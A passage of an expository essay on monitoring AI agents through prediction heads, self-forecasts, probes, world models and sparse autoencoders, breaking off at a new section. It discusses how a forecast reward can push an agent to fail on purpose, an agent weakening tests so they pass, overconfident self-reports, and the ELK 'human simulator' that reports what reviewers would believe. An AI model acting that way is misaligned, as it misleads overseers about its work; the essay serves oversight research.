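Suppose a coding agent is about to change the structure of a company's customer database. Before it starts, three heads give these probabilities:

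- 0.8 that the tests will pass;
- 0.1 that files outside the agent's folder will change;
- 0.6 that the agent will ask for approval within ten steps.

To train and score the heads, the developer needs rules precise enough for a program to apply to the log.

For the tests, the label is 1 if every test in a named set passes after the migration. If the agent never runs them, the program can run them on a saved copy. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) did this in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, saving the code after each of 79,480 edits by coding agents and evaluating every saved version.

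The program compares the outside files before and after the migration, and the label is 1 if any file differs. A list of the agent's commands isn't enough to set the label, because a command can run a script that writes to files the command doesn't mention.

To label the approval prediction, the program checks whether the agent asks for approval in the next ten steps. If the agent finishes after six steps without asking, the label is 0. If a person stops the run after six steps, the program assigns no label, because the agent might have asked on the seventh.

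Suppose the tests pass, the migration script overwrites a shared settings file outside the folder, and the agent never asks for approval.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Cross-entropy | *p* − *o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.22 | −0.2 |
| Outside files change | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.30 | −0.9 |
| Asks for approval | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.92 | +0.6 |

The Brier score is 1.21 / 3 = 0.40. With λ = 0.1 for every head, the forecasts add 0.34 to the agent's loss. The last column is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each head's raw score, before the head turns it into a probability. The gradient is largest in magnitude for the forecast about outside files, which was the furthest off.

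Each question is also a general value function about the agent's own policy. For the approval question, the cumulant is 0, and the prediction ends when the agent asks for approval or after ten steps, with a terminal value of 1 if it asked and 0 if it didn't. The head could therefore learn by temporal-difference learning, without waiting for the outcome. If the agent hasn't asked after one step, the earlier forecast for "within ten steps" should match the new forecast for "within nine".

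The forecast about approval is a self-prediction, because it concerns what the agent will do. The forecast about tests is an outcome prediction. The forecast about outside files combines both, because it depends on which commands the agent runs and what those commands do.

### Forecasts of success without training

Most research on language models' outcome predictions has the models state their chance of success. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models for the probability that they knew the answer to a question, and found that the models could predict which questions they would get right. An agent, by contrast, has to forecast the result of dozens of actions, many of which it hasn't yet chosen.

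In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short programming tasks. They asked each model to forecast its chance of success on each task and separately had it attempt the task. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher forecasts for the tasks they could do.

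They then offered each model a series of nine paid jobs. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. The models saw the results of earlier jobs, yet all still forecast success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs and roughly broke even. The models' choices were about as good as their stated probabilities allowed, so the main problem was the forecasts. This match suggests that the forecasts and the choices drew on the same information, although it doesn't prove that one caused the other.

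In a third experiment, ten models worked on 500 software tasks and gave a new forecast after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of each model made the forecasts, either after reading the task and the code or after reviewing the finished solution. The table includes the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

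| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after review | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution didn't improve the forecasts and may have made them worse, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. In one case, the forecast before the attempt was 45% because the task required an exact name that the model couldn't look up. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewing copy gave it an 82% chance of success, but the solution failed.

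All three models' forecasts had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast would have had. Giving every GPT task a probability of 0.35 would score 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23 (lower is better), but the model scored 0.33 before the attempts and 0.40 after review.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by telling the reviewer to look for bugs. For GPT, this lowered the forecasts by about the same amount for right and wrong solutions, and a simple numerical correction to the ordinary forecasts gave much better calibration. Such a correction can't improve the AUROC, because it leaves the tasks in the same order.

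More recent models sometimes err on the pessimistic side. *AgentTime* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median actual times were 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. These forecasts only cover duration, so the models could still be overconfident about whether they will succeed.

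### What training on outcomes improves

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to make better forecasts while it learned to do household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. The agent attempted each task six times. Each attempt's result, *Y*, was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it served as the label for every forecast *c* during that attempt. The agent earned a forecast reward of

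$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

as well as a reward for success.

This reward can also encourage the agent to fail, because it depends on how predictable the agent is. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and reports *p* accurately, its expected forecast reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). It could earn the full 1 by failing every time and forecasting failure. Adding a reward of 1 for success makes the expected total 1 + *p*², so failing on purpose lowers the total. But if the forecast reward counted double, the total would be 2 − *p* + 2*p*², which falls as *p* rises from 0 to 0.25, so an agent in that range could gain by succeeding less often. A head with a blocked gradient can't create this incentive, because its loss doesn't update the policy.

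Hathidara's agents showed no sign of the problem. They succeeded about 20% of the time before and after training. Their average calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and their Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

Most of that improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. A constant forecast of 0.057 would have a Brier score of 0.054. The AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, and over the first three steps it rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

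Hathidara also compared stated forecasts with an internal signal, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, on recorded runs in three environments. Before training, this uncertainty predicted success better than the model's stated confidence, but after training, the stated forecasts were better in all three environments. In an online shopping simulation, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.43 for the uncertainty signal. A head on the full hidden state might do better than this single number, but Hathidara didn't test one.

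### Hard tasks and failing runs

A forecaster can get a high AUROC just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A forecaster that gives every attempt at the first task a 0.9 chance of success, and every attempt at the second a 0.1 chance, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it gives the same forecast to all ten attempts at a task, so it can't predict which of them will fail.

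In the larger datasets studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC were between different combinations of task and model. Within a single task, early forecasts had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early saved resources only once the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Hathidara's results fit this pattern. In ALFWorld, within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no reliable gain. The agent had learned to recognise at the first step which tasks it would fail. In a second environment, TextWorld, within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over whole runs.

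Forecasts can also score well by tracking how long a run has lasted. In two of Hathidara's three sets of recorded runs, the number of steps and the length of the output predicted success better than the trained forecasts did.

Silva and colleagues came closest to testing a prediction head on a coding agent's hidden state. They trained linear probes on two open models to tell whether the current program passed its tests, with AUROCs of up to 0.83. Other probes predicted whether the program would pass after a given number of further steps. For one model, the AUROC fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for 25 steps ahead on one set of tasks, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on another.

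These results show that the activations contain information relevant to a later outcome, but not necessarily that the agent is looking ahead. A program's label stays the same until the next edit, and the median run had only two edits in 52 steps. A probe that detects whether the current program works will therefore often be right about the program 25 steps later. The activations may also reveal how hard the task is. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested hidden-state probes on 10,000 runs from the same dataset, and these too were weak early on at separating good and bad attempts at the same task.

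For the database migration, a forecast of 0.8 may therefore mean only that the agent's migrations of this kind usually pass. That could help a manager decide whether to assign the task to the agent, but it wouldn't help someone watching the migration decide whether to stop it.

### Forecasts of what the environment will do

An agent can predict what it will see after its next action. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains a language model to do this with the same weights it uses to act. When booking a flight, for example, the model may predict the error message that will appear if it enters an invalid date. Each action the agent takes supplies a training label, which is the page that appears next.

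Such a forecast usually comes without a probability. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a customer-service agent considers several replies the customer might give, then predicts one. An overseer can check whether the prediction was right, but can't apply the Brier score unless the agent also states how likely the reply was.

The next observation may also leave out what matters. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an observation contains only what a particular step happens to reveal. If the migration command prints "done" whether or not it has damaged any records, an agent can predict the output perfectly without knowing whether records were damaged. The paper instead has the agent identify what it needs to know before it acts, then builds training examples from earlier runs that contain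 the answer. The same approach could help a developer choose questions for heads, though an agent and its supervisor may need to know different things.

Researchers usually train agents on such forecasts to make them act better. *WMLLM* (2026) goes further than most by requiring the agent to predict the consequences of a proposed solution before trying it, and the prediction error becomes part of the training signal. This design is useful for supervision because the agent makes its prediction before the result exists and can't adjust it afterwards.

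### Forecasts of the agent's own behaviour

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions and another to predict the first model's answers. The first model did better, and they concluded that it had privileged access to information about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the reply from critics that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

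Later evidence supports the critics. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and then judged their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Other models judged the writer's temperature from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than the others.

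*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their behaviour with what they did. A model's answers about itself fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The other models' answers about themselves were a better guide to its behaviour (0.35) than its own answers were (0.24). Larger models were better at describing how AI assistants behave in general, but not at identifying their own habits. The models did have distinct habits to identify, since in tests of agents nearly all of the measurable variation in behaviour was specific to the model.

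Training can produce more specific self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that researchers fine-tuned to make choices using randomly chosen weights, such as how much one feature of a product should count relative to another. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the weights behind their choices (0.54 and 0.50), although the models couldn't see their earlier choices when they answered. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights. But the fine-tuning may also have stored a description of the new preferences, which the models could repeat without observing how they made a decision.

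*Strangers to Themselves* also reports that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improves its predictions of that behaviour but changes the behaviour too. A prediction head whose gradient is blocked from reaching the rest of the model leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. If self-knowledge offers so little advantage, a separate model may also forecast requests for approval about as well as the agent can.

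The choice of training runs also affects a forecaster's accuracy. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains an agent to forecast its own next few actions, but only from successful runs, because learning from failures would push the shared network towards bad behaviour. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and asks for approval in 90% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones. It asks in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of all runs, but a forecaster trained only on successes would predict 90%. Training only on successes works for improving the agent, but it would make a supervisor who relied on the forecasts too confident that the agent will ask.

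### When labels record what people believe

The company can't answer every question about a migration from logs. If it wants to know whether every customer's record will survive intact, it might ask reviewers to inspect finished databases and then train a head on their verdicts. The head could learn to forecast either damage to the records or only the damage a reviewer will notice.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with a thought experiment. A model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions for which the predicted video looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the video it predicts looks fine. The challenge is to train a "reporter", an added output that answers questions about what is really happening.

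A reporter could be a "direct translator", which gives the answer that the model's internal representation supports, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them.

Mistaken labels make this worse. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 migrations and miss the damage in 30 of them. A head that always forecasts the truth will disagree with 30 labels, so training will favor a head that imitates the reviewers and disagrees with none.

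Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses several proposed remedies, each with a counterexample. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the situations that would fit the video, and answer as if it were true, so its answers would vary without being more truthful. A contest entry, *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, proposed making the model rely on the reporter's answers to predict the video, so that answers based only on what people can see would make its predictions worse. This resembles the embedded self-prediction model and could have the same weakness, since the answers might carry information that their wording doesn't reveal.

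Labels based on later outcomes don't depend on the reviewer's beliefs. A program could compare every customer record with a backup, and the head would learn to predict the result. If the comparison takes a lot of time or computation, the company could run it on a random sample of migrations and use the head for the rest.

A prediction head helps only with outcomes that somebody measures. In the thought experiment, the model already trains on outcomes as the cameras later show them, but the video can differ from what happened in the room. Likewise, if an agent weakens a test to get it to pass, the head may correctly predict that the tests will pass even though the database is broken.

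Outcomes also go missing when people act on the forecasts, as with the robot that never tries to reach the dock. If managers cancel every migration with a forecast below 0.3, the head gets no new labels for the migrations it rated worst, unless the company runs some of them on a copy of the database.

### What frontier developers have published

No frontier developer appears to have published a monitoring tool that uses prediction heads to forecast an agent's actions or their results. The closest work uses probes to classify what is happening now. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes itself as part of a line of research on probes as safety monitors that need little computation, for example to detect misuse. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC above 0.91 for probes that detect conversations in which a mistake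 could do serious harm. These probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, with a small fraction of the computation.

These probes show that a developer can add a small output that reads a large model's activations during use. To turn one into a forecasting head, the developer would have to train it on labels from later in the log instead of labels about the current text. For coding agents, much of the labelling could be automatic, since developers already run tests to reward the models during training. People would still have to choose the questions, and according to the paper on high-stakes probes, a monitor will miss any risk nobody thought to include.

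## What each strategy costs in performance and computation

A small output such as a probe adds little to the cost of running a large model. It costs more to build an agent around the questions people may ask, or to study a whole network without a question in mind. There are four kinds of cost to separate:

- reward lost, when an agent does its job less well because it also has to answer questions;
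- computation added, in training or in use;
- human effort, such as choosing questions or interpreting features;
- capability forgone, when a developer picks a less developed kind of system because people can query it.

### Reward lost in a grid world

The most direct measurement of lost reward comes from Zakershahrak, whose network answers point, set, path and comparative queries. One part of the network processes a map of the grid. Another turns the query into a list of numbers representing its type and its details, such as the destination and the number of steps allowed. An attention step uses the query to pick out relevant information from the map, then sends the result to one of four modules:

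- The reachability module produces a map of the cells within reach. It has a direct link to the network's first layer, which preserves fine detail.
- The path module picks waypoints one after another and estimates the distance.
- The comparison module processes two goals in the same way, then estimates from the difference between them which is better.
- The policy module gives a probability for each action.

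The printed formula for the comparison module can't be right. It uses the absolute difference between the goals, which is the same in either order, so the module's output couldn't indicate which goal is better. The code presumably uses a different formula.

Training combines a loss for reward, a loss for each type of query, and a penalty for contradictions, such as marking the dock as within 10 steps but putting it 12 steps away. Zakershahrak trained agents on reward alone, on queries alone, and on both, in grids of 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells with obstacles and sparse rewards. He scored predictions of reachability by overlap, the number of cells in both the predicted and true maps divided by the number in at least one of them. If the robot can reach 40 cells and the module marks 40, of which 36 are correct, the overlap is 36/44, or 0.82.

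| Training | Return | Reachability overlap | Error in distance | Comparisons correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.89 | 0.72 | 8.4 | 74% |
| Reward and queries | 0.82 | 0.97 | 2.1 | 88% |
| Queries only | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 92% |

Learning to answer queries reduced the agent's return by 0.07, or about 8%. Both returns have a margin of ±0.03, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Zakershahrak emphasizes the bottom row, which he takes as evidence that knowledge and control need different representations. But the agent in that row wasn't trained to earn reward, so its low return isn't surprising. He also doesn't explain how the reachability module learned to answer at all in the agent trained only on reward, which makes the 0.72 hard to interpret.

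Some of the lost return may come from how he balanced the losses. He divides each query loss by its own running average, so as a loss falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the multiplier on its gradient rises from 2 to 100. A nearly perfect module can therefore still have a large effect on the shared layers. The specialised modules don't seem to be the problem, because the return fell by a further 0.04 without them.

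The modules add about 40% more parameters, but the network runs only the relevant one for each query. The network answered most queries in under 10 milliseconds, while exact planning programs needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

These results come from a single-author preprint that used small, fully predictable grids whose true rules supplied the right answers. Zakershahrak also says his design beats extracting answers after training, but the agent he compared it with answered queries by running a search. The experiment therefore doesn't compare built-in answers with probes or any other interpretability method.

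### When extra predictions help an agent learn

Added predictions, which researchers call auxiliary tasks, can also improve performance. An agent that rarely earns a reward learns little from rewards alone, and the predictions give its network more to learn from.

An influential example is UNREAL, an agent introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016). It adds three losses to that of A3C, a method that trains a policy on several streams of experience at once:

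$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}}$$

The first extra loss (VR) trains the value function further on stored experience. The second, pixel control (PC), trains the agent to change parts of its screen as much as possible. The third (RP) trains it to predict the next reward from the three previous frames. According to *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), UNREAL, which adds these losses to A3C, needed less experience than A3C alone. The extra tasks help by shaping the network they share with the policy, not by choosing actions.

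Pixel control is a general value function whose cumulant is the change in the pixels, and the agent learns the policy that maximises this change. An owner could check its predictions, but few owners would want to know how much a robot can change its camera image. UNREAL's tasks were chosen to help it learn, so they won't necessarily answer an owner's questions.

Predictions that make an agent easier to interpret sometimes also help it learn. The readable cumulants in Lin and colleagues' embedded self-prediction agent seem to have helped it learn Tug of War, though they gave it information that the ordinary agents lacked.

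It isn't clear why extra targets helped UNREAL and hurt Zakershahrak's agent. Sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation, because his grids also had sparse rewards. The effect may depend on which targets the designer adds and how much weight each one gets. A developer who can't tolerate any loss of reward can stop the added outputs' gradients from reaching the shared network, as with the heads for language models, and accept less accurate answers.

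### MuZero's model of what matters

An agent can plan with a learned world model and still tell its owner almost nothing about the world. DeepMind's MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, in Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero planned with the actual rules of the game, so anyone could check the positions it considered. MuZero learns its own model, which consists of three functions:

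$$z^0 = h(s), \qquad (z^{k+1}, u^k) = g(z^k, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

MuZero's first function turns the current situation into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third predicts the agent's policy and the value. During training, MuZero runs its model through the actions from a stretch of real experience and corrects the predicted rewards, policies and values. This training doesn't require a hidden state to resemble what the agent will see. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) therefore calls MuZero's world model implicit.

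The idea behind such models is value equivalence. A model $\tilde m$ is value equivalent to the real environment $m^*$ for a set of policies Π and a set of functions *V* if, for every policy π in Π, every function *v* in *V* and every state *s*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde m,\pi}[R + \gamma v(S') \mid s] = \mathbb{E}_{m^*,\pi}[R + \gamma v(S') \mid s]$$

Here *R* is the next reward and *S*′ the next state. Suppose turning right takes the warehouse robot to a clear aisle worth 8 half the time and a blocked aisle worth 4 the other half. A model could predict that the robot always arrives somewhere worth 6. If we ignore the discount, this prediction gives the correct value for turning right, even though no such place exists. The robot could choose well with this model, but its owner couldn't use it to find out how often the aisle is blocked.

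If the set *V* also included a function that is 1 in a blocked aisle and 0 elsewhere, the model would have to predict 0.5 for that function as well as 6 for the value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model is left. A developer could therefore make such a model more informative by also training it on the owner's questions, but the model would need enough capacity to answer them.

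*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses this theory to explain MuZero's training loss. He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether the trained models are value equivalent in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real environment gave.

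For the agents' own behaviour, predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but errors grew steadily over the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the larger its model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later.

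This also limited planning. MuZero's policy network normally steers its search towards actions the agent already favours. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate.

Even predicted reward, the part of MuZero's model that a person can check, is least reliable for unfamiliar actions, and a supervisor would naturally ask what would happen if the robot did something it never does. But He and colleagues studied three simple environments with no randomness, and they warn against applying their results to related agents that train on additional losses.

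### Models that predict observations

Other agents learn a model by predicting their next observation. The Dreamer agents, for example, learn such a model and then train their policies entirely on experience it generates. If the warehouse robot had such a model, its owner could ask to see the camera image it predicts for a right turn.

As He and colleagues explain, predicting images accurately takes large networks and careful design, and a model can waste capacity on details that don't matter to the task. The robot's model, for example, would have to learn about peeling paint and moving shadows. But an image gives a model far more information than a reward does, so He and colleagues expect that predicting observations could help an agent generalise when it has little data. They didn't test this, so their study doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses by making readable predictions.

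A predicted image can also be accurate overall but wrong about something important. A person who takes up 20 pixels of a 64 × 64 image fills less than 0.5% of it. A model that leaves the person out may receive only a small penalty in training, so a supervisor would still want a separate prediction of whether anyone is in the aisle.

The Alberta Plan's transition model is closer to MuZero's on this point because it predicts states rather than observations, so its owner wouldn't get an image unless someone added an output that produces one.

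### Reading activations and replacing them

Reading a network's activations doesn't change its performance, because the researcher works on a copy and the network keeps computing with the originals. Replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction lowers performance, because the reconstruction is imperfect and its errors affect every later layer.

Researchers test whether an autoencoder's features capture everything the model uses by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. If they did, the model would perform just as well. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

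The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which is how much of the increase in loss from setting all the activations to zero the reconstruction avoids. Zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If zeroing raised the loss from its normal value of 2 to 12, a score of 98.2% would still leave an increase of 0.18. Scores also differ very little between autoencoders. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.995 and one trained on 500 million scored 0.997.

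*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives more recent figures for nine open models. Delisle and Tan replaced the activations in a middle layer and measured the increase in cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The table includes the four models closest in size.

| Model | Original loss | Increase, standard autoencoder | Increase, corrected autoencoder |
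|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |

For Llama, the increase of 0.089 means the probability of the correct token was typically about 9% lower. These autoencoders were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones should do better. But Delisle and Tan replaced only one layer, and replacing several would make errors more likely to build up.

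The correction deals with a problem in how researchers score reconstructions. In many models, a few enormous activation values put nearly all the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder can score very well by reproducing that direction and little else. If the direction accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

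When the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance ($w_1$ = 0.99), an autoencoder that leaves 0.2% of the total variance unexplained leaves 20% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The correction, which removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards, cut the loss from replacement by 44% in Qwen but by only about 3% in Llama and Gemma-2-9B.

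Reading features doesn't reduce the model's performance, but the figures still matter to an overseer who does nothing else. The model predicts better with its original activations than with the reconstruction, so the autoencoder leaves out information that the model uses, and an overseer looking only at the list of active features won't see it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features entirely, and that researchers have no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

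Researchers can also change a few features without replacing everything else. In one experiment, Delisle and Tan changed the strengths of five features and added only the resulting difference to the original activations. This kept the information that the autoencoder had missed, so any change in the output came from the edit rather than from a poor reconstruction.

### The computation behind a feature dictionary

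Training autoencoders for a whole model takes a lot of computation. For its first Gemma Scope collection, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the computing power it had used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters, over 20 times as many as the five models have together.

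Some autoencoders cover several layers at once so researchers can follow a computation from one layer to the next. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. The computation they require would grow just as fast, but McDougall and colleagues kept it roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping calculations for inactive features.

Autoencoders with more features also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training an autoencoder on GPT-4 grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where *n* is the number of features. Doubling the features takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. If the computation per token also doubles, the total computation roughly triples. Larger language models also need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy.

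A developer has to train the autoencoders only once per model, and other researchers can use them if the developer releases them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for instance, provides autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Training a probe or a prediction head takes much less computation, but researchers can use it to answer only one question.

Running a trained autoencoder takes much less computation than training it. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the trained encoder processed about 1.8 million tokens a second on one A10G graphics processor. A search method that finds better feature strengths processed only 13,000 tokens a second, so it suits later analysis better than live monitoring.

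Testing an explanation can take far more computation than finding it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports about 250 GPU-hours of experiments, including work with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Tracing the features that led to each output took 10 of those hours. Nearly all the rest went to changing groups of features to see whether they influenced the model as expected.

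### The work left for people

Most of the human effort in building answers into an agent comes before training. For each type of question, Zakershahrak had to design a module and write a program to supply the right answers. That is manageable in a grid world, but a real warehouse has no complete rules for calculating the answers, so its engineers would have to measure outcomes instead. Once the questions and measurements exist, the agent can keep training on them without anyone interpreting its network.

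Interpretability requires human work after training, and some of it has to be repeated for each new model. McDougall and colleagues could reuse their autoencoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training them a little further. But a feature's label may not carry over even when an autoencoder is retrained on the same model. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on each language model, with different random starting weights, and ranked the features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In five of the ten models for which they ranked features, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50, on average, had no match in another run. In these models, a researcher who labelled the most important features first would mostly be labelling features specific to that run. With the correction for the dominant direction, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features in the affected models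 had a match.

Language models can do some of the labelling. Delisle and Tan had one model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. When Qwen described a random sample of features from standard autoencoders, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.83 if the inactive examples were random passages, but only 0.64 to 0.71 if they were passages in which a similar feature was active. These descriptions may be good enough to narrow a search, but a person would need to check one before relying on it to explain an agent's decision.

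### The cost of choosing a different system

None of these figures includes the capability a developer loses by choosing a different kind of agent. The 8% loss in the grid world is the difference between two agents of the same design, neither of which can edit code or book a flight. A company that needs a coding agent couldn't use a grid-world system for that work, however well it answered queries.

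Interpretability largely avoids this problem because researchers can apply it to whatever system performs best, if they have access to its activations. Prediction heads also avoid most of it, since a developer can add them to a pretrained language model. The kind of agent Sutton proposes would build its knowledge from its own experience instead of starting from a pretrained model, so it would first have to become capable enough to be worth using in place of a language model.

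## Learning from experience or pretraining on text as the route to frontier AI

The leading developers build their systems from a network pretrained on text, but Sutton expects agents that learn mainly from their own experience to overtake these systems. How this dispute is resolved will partly determine whether frontier systems could be designed around predictions or could only have them added to a language model.

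His fullest recent statement of the case is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, a former student who helped create DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The paper describes a hypothetical health assistant that reads a user's wearable devices for months or years. Before it recommends a gym, its world model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change, and later readings correct the model. A user could ask for that forecast and check it against the same readings. But Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

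### Whether a language model has a goal

In September 2025 Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that large language models have no goal, and so no sense of better or worse. Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton answered that a goal has to be about changing the world, and that a model that predicts tokens doesn't influence which tokens arrive.

Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replies that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model guesses the next token of a text and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it gives the true token a probability *p*, its expected reward is *p*, and reinforcement learning would on average follow the gradient

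$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

Pretraining follows ∇log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right token. This gradient points the same way as ∇*p*, the expected gradient from rewarding correct guesses, but is 1/*p* times as large. When *p* is 0.001, it is a thousand times larger, because pretraining shows the model the right token instead of telling it only whether its guess was right. This doesn't answer Sutton's objection, though, because the text already fixes the next word, so the model never has to do something now for a later benefit.

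A better reply is that developers no longer stop at pretraining. A model that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning, and solving problems counts as a goal by Sutton's own standard. He accepts this for mathematics, but says mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds. That distinction doesn't help him much with coding agents, because a coding agent works on a particular machine, with missing files and outdated libraries that no known rules describe, and finds out what a command does by running it. So this premise is true of models that have only been pretrained, but not of the agents that developers now sell.

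### Whether it predicts what will happen

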